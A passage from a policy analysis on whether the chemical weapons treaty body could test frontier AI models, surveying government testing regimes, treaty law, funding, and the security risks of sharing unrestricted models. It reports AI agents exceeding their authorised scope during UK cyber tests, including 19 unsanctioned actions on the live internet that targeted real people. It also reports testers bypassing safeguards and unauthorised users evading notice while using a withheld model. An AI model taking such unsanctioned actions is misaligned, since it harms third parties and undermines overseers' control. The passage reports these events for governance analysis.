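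The institute's studies with human participants come closer to measuring uplift. In one, novices were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology task with AI models as with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute checked the task in a laboratory. Other internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory work with a model's help, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at helping people work out why an experiment had failed.

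The ratio alone doesn't show how many people succeeded. A rise from 2% to 10% and a rise from 16% to 80% are both fivefold, but the second would be far more alarming. The laboratory work is still stronger evidence than Amazon's results, which were based on expert scores for written plans. A similar trial with harmless chemistry tasks would show whether good instructions help beginners once they have to handle materials.

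The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes more than CAISI does. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined two years of tests on more than 30 frontier systems. The report aggregates results to show trends, so readers can't look up how a particular model performed in chemistry. AISI also withholds some of its methods and research aims because they are sensitive.

Recent publications still lean towards biology. The AI Security Institute lists two posts from 26 October 2026 under "Chem-Bio", but both are about biological AI tools. One reports that leaving hazardous material out of the training data made open-weight protein models safer, though further training could undo the protection. The other describes a test of whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such tools gives less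 protection than it seems to.

Funding explains some of the difference between the two institutes. AP gives CAISI's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times as many. By either estimate, the United States has most of the leading developers but spends much less than Britain on testing their models. UK AISI has still had accidents despite its greater resources. After an agent exceeded its authorised scope during a test on 28 July 2026, the institute planned to add active monitoring, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

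### A nuclear agency and a developer

Model testing by the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the closest existing parallel to what a chemical weapons body might do, because the agency's expertise is in weapons, not AI. NNSA is part of the Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear arsenal and works to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Its partnership with Anthropic began in 2024 and is voluntary.

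Much of the information about nuclear weapons is secret by law, so a private developer can't assemble a set of correct answers and check its own model against them. Anthropic therefore made Claude available in a Top Secret computing environment, where NNSA's specialists could question it. The agency could then tell the company only what it was free to share.

The first model NNSA tested, Claude 3 Sonnet, had been on sale since March 2024, so the tests did not depend on early access. Anthropic does not specify in its public account whether NNSA received a version without refusal training. The partnership is good evidence that a weapons agency can test a commercial model securely, but weaker evidence that developers will give such an agency an unrestricted model.

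The two organisations then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. NNSA supplied a list of signs that distinguish the two, which Anthropic used to generate hundreds of artificial prompts. Some imitated a person who wants a weapon, and others a student or an engineer with an ordinary question. Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic could test the classifier without giving its customers' data to NNSA.

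Anthropic reported in August 2025 that, in preliminary tests on artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was about 96%. The test prompts were written from the same list of signs that had guided the classifier's design, so these figures do not measure how well it would catch a real proliferator who was trying to avoid attention.

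A classifier can raise no false alarms in a small test and still raise many in real use. If it wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a test of 100 harmless prompts. Over a million real conversations about medicine, energy or history, it would raise 30,000 false alarms. When the company used its classifier on some of Claude's traffic, the classifier did flag harmless conversations as events in the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons. The company dealt with these false alarms by reviewing groups of flagged conversations together.

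The partnership doesn't cover chemistry, but the same method could work there. Chemical weapons inspectors could list signs that distinguish suspicious conversations from industrial or academic ones, and a developer could use those signs to write prompts that test its filters. The inspectors would not need access to any model for this, unrestricted or not. Their job would be harder than NNSA's, though. Few people have an everyday reason to ask how a nuclear weapon works in detail, but industrial chemists legitimately handle many toxic chemicals, so a chemical filter would probably have more borderline cases.

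### The European Commission's powers

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, if the documents the Commission has requested don't settle the question. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission's AI Office carries out the evaluations and must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

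The Commission can request access through the interface that software developers use, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That phrase seems broad enough to include a helpful-only version, particularly if refusals would prevent the Commission from assessing a risk. But Article 92 doesn't mention models without safeguards, and a developer could dispute that reading. The Act gives the Commission a strong position in such a dispute by allowing it to fine a developer that fails to provide access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

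Developers may put a model on the European market without waiting for the Commission to test it. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk, which is based mainly on the computing power used in training. The Commission may therefore know about a model during development, but it can evaluate the model at any time and would often do so after release.

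Testing before release depends more on the Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily and can use to show that they comply with the Act. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four kinds of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Signatories also agree to involve independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

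Signatories are to provide access suited to the risk for their evaluations, including, as appropriate, the model version with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues base their claim that helpful-only access is the minimum on this provision. But the developer chooses the external evaluator and does not have to choose a government agency or a treaty body. The OPCW could qualify if it had the staff and a developer wanted its help.

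Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, with one part of the contract reserved for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Chemical weapons specialists could therefore get access to a model through the Commission, which has the power to demand it. The Act's confidentiality rules would limit what they could share with their own organisation.

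### Have the tests changed or delayed a release?

American officials restricted two releases in June 2026, both over cybersecurity. Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as O'Brien reports, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On the same day OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary.

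The evidence that government testing caused these restrictions is weak. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it attributes to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Alex Stamos, a security expert who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5, found no risk that other public models didn't also present.

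Testing has had a clearer effect on safeguards than on release dates. In the documents published with their June models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. In 2025, however, CAISI's testers found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. NNSA's work led to a new filter on Claude.

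UK AISI's findings have not led to reliable safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes protections as improving, but testers could still bypass them in every system the institute had examined.

No chemical test in these published cases changed or delayed a release. Amazon changed its model after the radiological result, but those changes followed the company's own study, not a government's. It may have happened in secret, because a developer could have altered a model after a classified chemical test and neither side would have to disclose it. A chemical weapons body that asked for access now could cite government testing as a precedent, but not a public example of that testing reducing a chemical risk.

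| | CAISI | UK AISI | NNSA | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements; a separate voluntary process under the June 2026 order | Voluntary access | Voluntary partnership with Anthropic | Article 92 of the AI Act, backed by fines |
| When access comes | Before and after release; under the order, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before and after release | After release for the first model tested | At any time; no approval needed before release |
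| Safeguards removed | Frequently reduced or removed; the order doesn't specify | Helpful-only models and selected protections switched off in OpenAI's tests | Not specified publicly | Not specified in the Act; the Code provides for the least restricted version as appropriate |
| Chemistry | In CAISI's remit; not in the order's testing provisions | Yes, with private question sets | No, nuclear only | Yes, as one of the Code's required risks |
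| Who takes part | Five developers and specialists from several departments | Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic and government nuclear specialists | Developers, the AI Office and any experts it appoints |
| What becomes public | No new model reports since June 2026, as of November | Trends, selected studies and some findings on named models | Anthropic's summary and the classifier's test figures | No general duty to publish test results |

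## Could a treaty body obtain such access?

The OPCW could test an unrestricted model before release if a developer offered one and the developer's government did not object. The organisation can't demand a model, and it is not known to have asked for one. Its advisers want closer contact with AI companies but have not recommended testing unreleased products.

### What the OPCW's advisers recommended

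The OPCW's Director-General announced a working group on AI in July 2024 and gave it all of 2025 to study how the technology could affect the treaty. According to the OPCW, the group's 15 members came from 14 States Parties and included people from the Scientific Advisory Board, academia, and the technology and chemical industries. They heard 26 presentations, half of them by invited experts. The European Union and the United States helped pay for the work, and China hosted one of the three full meetings, in Shanghai.

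In March 2026, the group published 16 recommendations, none of which was for early or unrestricted access to frontier models. The group wants the Secretariat to strengthen its ties with organisations that work on AI safety and to form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals. Through these partnerships, the OPCW would teach developers about the treaty and the risks that AI poses to it. Information would therefore flow mostly from the OPCW to the companies, but testing a model would also require information from the companies.

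The group also recommends keeping an up-to-date list of vendors whose AI software helps chemists plan how to make molecules. The Secretariat would pay special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check, and would try to make the vendors aware of the risks. The list would help the OPCW decide which specialist tools to examine, but it might omit general-purpose frontier models, because chemistry is only one of their uses.

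The group also wants the Secretariat to hire data scientists and software engineers. It proposes mapping the chemicals around known warfare agents, including predictions of how toxic each chemical is and how easily detectors would find it. However, the OPCW's advisers don't specify general-purpose models for this work.

The group discusses pre-release tests only as something vendors could do themselves. The idea comes from Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues, who proposed "red-flag" tests in 2025 to find biological AI models that could significantly help with high-consequence misuse. The group suggests that vendors of chemical planning software could run similar tests, check users' identities and filter their requests. It does not recommend that the OPCW run the tests or see the results.

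One subgroup came closer to Jogalekar's idea in September 2025. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), it discussed working with generative AI developers in the long term to watch for misuse, such as models generating chemicals on the treaty's schedules. The subgroup thought this should align with the work of the emerging AI safety institutes, some of which already test unreleased models. It also considered how the OPCW might adapt existing forms of AI governance, including these institutes, to set limits on high-risk models under the treaty. The final recommendations are vaguer and refer only to ties with "AI ethics and safety frameworks" and similar bodies.

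The omission doesn't mean the experts rejected early access. Their terms of reference covered signs of misuse, existing safeguards and tools the OPCW could adopt, but not who should test frontier models. The OPCW's April slides, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describe the group's analysis as "policy-neutral" and leave political considerations to the Director-General and the member states. Asking an American company for an unreleased model would be a political request as well as a scientific one.

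### What the treaty lets the OPCW demand

The CWC places duties on states, so the OPCW deals with companies through their governments. Even after an alleged chemical attack, the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" and depends on member states to take action, as the previous Director-General explained in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General* (2025). The OPCW therefore has even less basis for demanding a company's software.

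The working group accepts that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but suggests that the organisation could still contribute to certification standards for preventing misuse in chemistry. That could give the OPCW some influence without access to unrestricted models. For example, it could help specify what a chemical test should cover and leave developers or national agencies to run it.

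The treaty seems to let the OPCW accept a model that somebody offers. Article VIII requires the organisation to consider how advances in science and technology could help its verification work. It also requires the Secretariat to provide technical evaluation to member states, including evaluation of unscheduled chemicals. A voluntary test of whether a model helps with chemical weapons would fit these tasks reasonably well, although a member opposed to it could argue that the drafters had chemicals in mind, not software.

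The OPCW would almost certainly need an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention before it could demand models. Under Article XV, an amendment needs votes in favour from a majority of all States Parties (97 of 193) and no votes against. The United States, or any other member, could therefore block an amendment that gave the OPCW power over American developers.

### Could national laws fill the gap?

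The treaty also prohibits helping anyone to make chemical weapons, so a company that deliberately built a model for a chemical weapons programme would break the national laws that Article VII requires. But a developer can obey this prohibition without letting outsiders check whether its model could help someone make such weapons.

A government can go further than the treaty requires. It could pass a law requiring developers to report their chemical test results to its National Authority, which could share them with the OPCW. It could even require developers to give the OPCW a model. Such laws would matter mostly in the few countries where companies build frontier models. Elsewhere, a law would have little effect unless it made access a condition of selling in that country. The European Commission's powers already work this way, but they give access to the Commission and its appointed experts,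 not to a treaty body.

### Is it legal to design toxic molecules on a computer?

If the OPCW used a model to predict new agents, it would be producing designs for substances that nobody may make as weapons. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon covers chemicals, munitions and equipment, so a computer file describing a molecule is not a chemical weapon. However, the treaty also forbids states to "develop" chemical weapons and doesn't define the word. A state that designed an agent on a computer as the first step towards making it could well be in breach before it did any laboratory work.

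Whether the work is allowed therefore depends on its purpose. Article II permits work for purposes directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. Predicting an agent in order to prepare detectors or medical treatments fits that description. The OPCW is not a party to the treaty, but its members could hardly let it do research that they had forbidden themselves.

Purpose is hard to prove. Inspectors can compare the type and quantity of a physical chemical with what its owner claims to need. A few grams might be plausible for testing a detector, but several tonnes would not be. Files have no comparable limit, and a list of 10,000 predicted agents would look the same in a defensive programme as in an offensive one. This problem matters much less when testers only measure a model's abilities, because they don't need to design anything new.

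### The case for compulsory disclosure

Sofi (2026), a public policy researcher at Virginia Tech, argues in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that voluntary contact between the OPCW and AI companies is not enough. He starts from an Anthropic job advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, who would design tests of the company's models and respond to signs of misuse. The advertisement asked for at least five years' experience of defence against chemical weapons or explosives. OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar post for biological and chemical risks. Sofi compares these specialists to a treaty body's verification officers, except that they answer to a company's board and chief executive, who can overrule or dismiss them.

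He doubts that such arrangements will survive commercial competition. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Sofi agrees with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, that this reasoning should lead Anthropic to push for stronger regulation.

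He would require every frontier developer to submit its evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. He also wants permanent channels between developers and institutions such as the OPCW. He asks for less than Jogalekar does, because the outside body would receive test results instead of a model. The OPCW could begin with the chemists it already has, and no copy of an unrestricted model would leave the developer's control.

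But the OPCW would then see only what the company had chosen to test. Anthropic's automated tests for its September 2026 models covered biology but not chemistry, so a disclosure rule would have let the OPCW point out this gap in the evidence but would not have filled it. A rule that also specified a minimum set of chemical tests would be more useful, and the OPCW is well qualified to help write one.

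Some of Sofi's supporting claims are overstated or out of date. He writes that the companies' specialists have no counterparts in government with comparable technical depth, which overlooks NNSA's work on nuclear risks and UK AISI's on chemistry. When he wrote in April 2026, the European Commission could not yet use its power to demand access to models. His main point still holds, because neither European nor American law requires anyone to send the results to the OPCW. His proposal must also start with national governments, since the treaty gives the OPCW no authority over a company that refuses.

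### Staff, money and computers

The OPCW would need people who can test models as well as people who understand chemical weapons. Its advisers call AI expertise critical and want the Secretariat to recruit more of it, so that the OPCW can act as "an informed user and evaluator" of AI tools. This advice mostly concerns tools for the organisation's own work, such as software to process the declarations that states submit. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities requires different skills, including getting the best performance out of the model and designing trials with human participants.

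AI companies also compete with the OPCW for chemists. Anthropic's job advertisement lists the kind of experience people gain in defence ministries, national laboratories and international security bodies. A treaty body on a fixed budget would struggle to match the companies' pay.

Sabrina Dallafior, who became Director-General in July 2026, told member states in November that they had failed to pay about €20 million, or roughly 25% of the year's budget. All divisions would pause operational activities from 1 December, according to *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency TASS. These figures imply a total budget of about €80 million. The Associated Press estimates that UK AISI, Britain's testing institute, has around $80 million a year for AI alone, which is almost as much as the OPCW's entire budget.

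The OPCW would not need a programme on that scale to test one subject. Five specialists at €150,000 each would cost €750,000 a year, slightly less than 1% of its budget. That is affordable in a normal year but hard to justify when inspectors can't travel. In its November statement, Britain welcomed the money in the revised 2027 budget for industry inspections and the mission in Syria but mentioned no funds for testing AI.

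Individual members could pay for a small team through voluntary contributions, as the European Union and the United States did for the working group. Britain says it is the largest voluntary contributor for 2024–2026, and in November it announced about £230,000 for chemical safety and security, laboratories and technical expertise. American money looks less dependable. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

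Computing would be a smaller obstacle if the developer ran the model on its own servers and gave testers a secure connection. However, the OPCW's advisers recommend an "air-gapped" chatbot for everyday use, with no connection to outside networks, to protect sensitive information. Testers could not reach the developer's servers from such a system. The Secretariat would need a separate connected system for testing, or the developer would have to install the model inside a secure facility, as Anthropic did for NNSA. Installing it in The Hague would be a much bigger concession, because the model's weights would leave the company's premises.

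### A membership that accuses its own members

Member states would have to trust the Secretariat with the tests and one another with the results, while several of them accuse others of using chemical weapons. In a statement from the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, Britain told the November conference that Russia was the gravest threat to the treaty. Britain blames Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Britain, the 2020 poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the use of riot control agents against Ukrainian forces. Russia denies such accusations. In the same statement, Britain raised allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan and asked the Sudanese government to complete an investigation.

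The dispute extends to who runs the organisation. In 2023, Russia fell one vote short of keeping its seat on the Executive Council, the 41-member body that oversees the Secretariat. It has lost every election since. In November 2026 it received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). Ukraine's foreign minister welcomed the result and said a state that violates the treaty can't oversee it, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat* reports.

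TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026) quotes Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, complaining that countries with shared military and political interests now hold more than a third of the Council's seats. If his count is right, those countries could together block any decision on a matter of substance. The treaty requires two-thirds of all Council members, or 28 of 41, to approve such decisions, so any 14 members can block one. Russia also still has a vote in the annual conference.

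Wang Daxue, a senior Chinese diplomat, complained in November 2025 that geopolitics was dividing the OPCW and that members increasingly called votes instead of seeking consensus (China Daily, 2025). A programme to test mainly American models could easily become part of this dispute. American officials might fear that rivals would learn about the models, while Chinese and Russian officials might suspect that American companies were influencing the OPCW's judgement. Including Chinese models would make the programme fairer, but Chinese developers, and probably their government, would have to agree.

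Membership is also a poor guide to whether a government obeys the treaty. Syria joined in 2013, yet Bashar al-Assad's government continued to use chemical weapons, as Koblentz recounts. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), after the new government had begun to cooperate. If the OPCW had been testing models under Assad and sending full results to all members, his officials would have received them. A developer would therefore want to know whether the Secretariat could keep results from member states.

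These divisions don't prevent all technical cooperation. The AI working group, which received American funding and held a meeting in China, agreed on its recommendations by consensus. In 2026 the Executive Council unanimously supported the revised budget and a decision to strengthen the OPCW's ability to analyse biological toxins. A narrow test with clear limits on who sees the results might win similar support, but a general programme to judge the world's AI companies would be much less likely to.

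### American control over who tests first

Most of the developers that already give governments early access are American, so their cooperation with the OPCW would depend heavily on the US government. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline after a US government directive barred foreign nationals from using them. When the government partly lifted the directive two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress", O'Brien reports. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two models, stayed offline.

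A similar order would exclude nearly all of the OPCW's staff. The Director-General is Swiss, and the treaty requires her to recruit staff from as wide a range of countries as possible. In theory, the Secretariat could assemble an all-American team to test an American model. But the treaty forbids staff to take instructions from any government, and other member states would have reason to doubt a result that only American citizens had been allowed to check.

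The June order concerned cybersecurity and applied to two named models, so it doesn't establish a general policy on chemistry or international officials. Washington might make an exception for a treaty body, but its decisions were hard to predict. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing who got access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The OPCW could spend months preparing a test and then lose access within a day.

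A dispute in September showed that even close allies may have to wait for access. OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished testing them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official defended it by saying "they're American companies" and said this was the policy for every new frontier model. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI.

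The administration appears to have changed its mind within three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph said developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the change, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The exact terms are unclear because both the request and its reversal became public through newspaper reports. Perhaps American agencies still go first and only the length of the wait has changed.

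The OPCW would probably get access later than Britain. UK AISI has tested American models since 2023, and it belongs to a government that shares intelligence with the United States. The OPCW has no such testing record, and its members include Russia and China. If a developer made a model available 30 days before release and American agencies took the first 20, UK AISI and the OPCW would have to share the remaining ten. The OPCW would then have little time to influence the release, particularly if it had to consult its members before reporting a problem.

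Access after release would be enough for studying new threats and would avoid much of this competition. The American government could also object to this, but would have a weaker reason to insist on going first.

The United States or Britain could also give the OPCW findings from its own tests without handing over a model. British officials might need the developer's consent, and perhaps the US government's, to share results about an American model. The OPCW would have to trust the national agency's work, and other member states might trust that work less.

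### Other treaty bodies and an international AI agency

Developers test biology more than any other subject, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation comparable to the OPCW. It has 189 parties and no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A small support unit in Geneva helps members run meetings and exchange information, but it has no inspectors or laboratories and would need a new mandate and many more staff to test models. For now, national agencies and private evaluators have to do any outside testing of biological risks.

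The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, has much more experience with AI. Paul Schneeweiss, an IAEA official, told the OPCW's working group that the agency uses AI daily to translate and sort public information and has built a secure chatbot for its staff. More than 300 staff attended a workshop on AI in January 2025, according to the OPCW's summary. These projects help inspectors do their existing work. Like the OPCW, the IAEA operates through agreements with states and has no authority over AI developers.

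Secrecy would also be a bigger problem for the IAEA than for the OPCW. To judge whether a model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know how such weapons work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping other states acquire them, so they can't simply share this knowledge with a multinational staff. This is one reason NNSA, a national weapons agency, is better placed than the IAEA to test Claude. The OPCW's chemists already study chemical weapons, so they could assess many answers without asking a government for secrets.

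A new international agency could avoid the limits of these older treaties. OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the world would probably need a body like the IAEA that could inspect the most powerful AI systems and require audits. A United Nations advisory body considered the idea in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It did not recommend an AI agency at that stage, but thought states might later need an institution with verification and enforcement powers.

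A treaty creating such an agency could give it the right to test unreleased models and oblige members to pass matching national laws. But the agency would work only if the United States and China joined, and both would have to let foreign officials examine products they regard as vital to national security. In the September dispute, Washington hesitated to share models even with Britain, which suggests how difficult this would be. The agency would also lack chemical weapons specialists at first, and would probably ask the OPCW for help with its chemical tests.

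### The November 2026 conference

OPCW members met in The Hague from 23 to 27 November 2026. According to TASS, the main items were the budget, Executive Council elections, implementation of the treaty and international cooperation in peaceful chemistry. Published accounts of the meeting mention no decision on AI or access to models.

Emerging technologies were already on the members' agenda in 2025. The Republic of Korea's *Agenda Item 21* (2025) praised the Secretariat and the Scientific Advisory Board for their attention to AI and noted that AI could serve both peaceful chemistry and harmful ends. At the 2026 conference, Britain urged members to make sure that the Secretariat's expertise and verification tools are ready for technological change before the next Review Conference, in 2028. Members use Review Conferences, held about every five years, to examine how the treaty is working and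 agree on priorities.

A formal mandate to test AI models is therefore unlikely before 2028. A voluntary trial could happen sooner, because it would not require a treaty amendment. The Director-General would need a willing developer, enough money for a small team and at least the tacit consent of the main member states. For an American model, she would also need assurance from the US government that her staff could use it.

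## What are the security risks of giving an outside body an unrestricted model?

Giving an outside body an unrestricted model creates four security risks. Someone could steal the model's weights, leak the test results or misuse the testers' access, and the model itself could cause damage during a test. Theft is much more likely if the developer hands over a copy of the model. The other three risks exist even if testers only send requests and read the answers.

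### Theft of the weights

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including staff of AI companies and national security agencies, and defined five security levels by the kind of attack a system can probably stop. The definitions below follow *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

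| Security level | Attacks the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations by those institutions (a plausible claim, not a likely one) |

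Someone who stole a model would avoid nearly all the cost of building it. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND estimated in 2024 that running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that the thief could also strip out the safeguards and pass on the modified model. Stealing a helpful-only version would just save the thief the work of removing those safeguards.

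Published assessments put developers well below the top of the scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, security varies between developers and may not be enough against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not a state that develops a new attack for one target.

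Governments can't count on stopping such attacks either. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for the top security level, appeared only in May 2026. It cites US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence and for enclosures that block radio signals. The OPCW is pausing operations for lack of money and could hardly afford to build similar facilities.

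If the OPCW held its own copy of the weights, attackers could target either the OPCW or the developer, whichever was easier to break into. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and several become easier when a developer shares the weights, including finding a less secure copy, going through a supplier, and abusing authorised access.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. RAND, however, had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, citing models from Meta and Mistral. Both statements can be true because someone with permission to hold the weights can leak them without a break-in. Sharing copies with outside bodies would particularly increase the risk of this kind of leak.

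Supporters of early access can reply that testers seldom need the weights. The developer can run the model on its own servers and let OPCW testers in The Hague send it requests, so a thief who broke into the OPCW would find no weights. RAND also notes that most uses of a model don't require reading all its weights, which makes it practical to protect the weights with interfaces that resist copying.

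This addresses most of the theft risk well, but someone could still use distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers. A helpful-only version would supply answers that the public version refuses to give. Distillation usually takes many requests, though, so the developer would have a chance to notice.

### Leaks of test results

Test results can be dangerous even if the model stays secure and is safe to release. If testers use a model to predict new toxic molecules, the resulting list is an information hazard wherever they store it. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers doesn't protect the list, because the testers need the model's answers to do their work.

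Results are also much easier to carry away than weights. A list of 10,000 molecules, at about 100 characters each, is one megabyte and fits in an email. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, at least a million times as much, and RAND notes that their size makes theft easier to detect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some secrets about how companies improve their models. Many test results can leak in the same way.

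A report on a model's abilities can be hazardous even if it names no molecules. For example, testers might divide a weapons project into ten stages and find that a model is useless for nine but excellent for one. The developer needs to know this to fix the problem, but a malicious chemist who read the report would learn which stage to use the model for and which stages require other help.

Threat anticipation carries a more lasting risk than measurement does. It can produce a list of toxic molecules, which stays dangerous after the developer changes the model because the molecules are still toxic. Measurement can reveal a weakness in the model, but that finding becomes less dangerous once the developer fixes the model, unless other models have the same weakness.

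Testers and journalists already treat some results as sensitive. In an article about UK AISI carried by The Indian Express, the New York Times described testers getting a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon, but agreed not to name the chatbot. Governments also disclose sensitive results. In June 2026, a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). Even without technical details, hostile governments learn from such a statement that the systems had vulnerabilities.

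Chemistry tests raise the same problem. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, which it had developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale withholds data from the test, as UK AISI does with its own question sets. But a ranking of the models by accuracy and willingness to answer would help an attacker choose one, even if the questions stayed secret.

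This risk begins with tests of the public product, and it grows with a helpful-only version and again with fine-tuning.

### Misuse by insiders and contractors

In April 2026 a small group of unauthorised users accessed Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. One of them had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for another company, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*. The group reportedly worked out the model's online location partly from information exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that works for AI developers. The group had accessed other unreleased Anthropic models before.

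The group said it had no malicious aims. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group's members gave the model simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the supplier's systems. Both articles rely on a Bloomberg report, which cited documents and one person familiar with the matter, so some details may be wrong.

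This case is the closest known parallel to what could go wrong at a treaty body. One person's approved access and some outside information were enough, so the group didn't need the weights. Limiting access to queries would not have prevented this, but it does let the developer cut off intruders once it finds them, which would be impossible if they had a copy of the weights.

People who misuse the model could be harder to find at a testing body than at an ordinary customer. A developer can watch for dangerous requests, but the people who used Mythos made harmless ones. At the OPCW, staff would make dangerous requests as part of their job. An employee who wanted help with a weapon could hide those requests among hundreds of similar ones from colleagues, and a helpful-only version would answer them.

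Contractors also bring risks from their own suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware, attackers breached Mercor through a third-party software tool and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Even if a developer thoroughly checked the OPCW's staff, it could still be exposed through one of the OPCW's software suppliers.

RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders are a major one. The methods RAND lists include bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. The last is hard for the OPCW to guard against, because it has to recruit from as many countries as possible and can't simply exclude nationals of states that a developer's government distrusts.

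### Accidents during testing

Accidents become a serious risk when testers let a model act on its own with tools or a network connection. The clearest case comes from a cybersecurity exercise that UK AISI ran 122 times in July 2026, with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet and targeted real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

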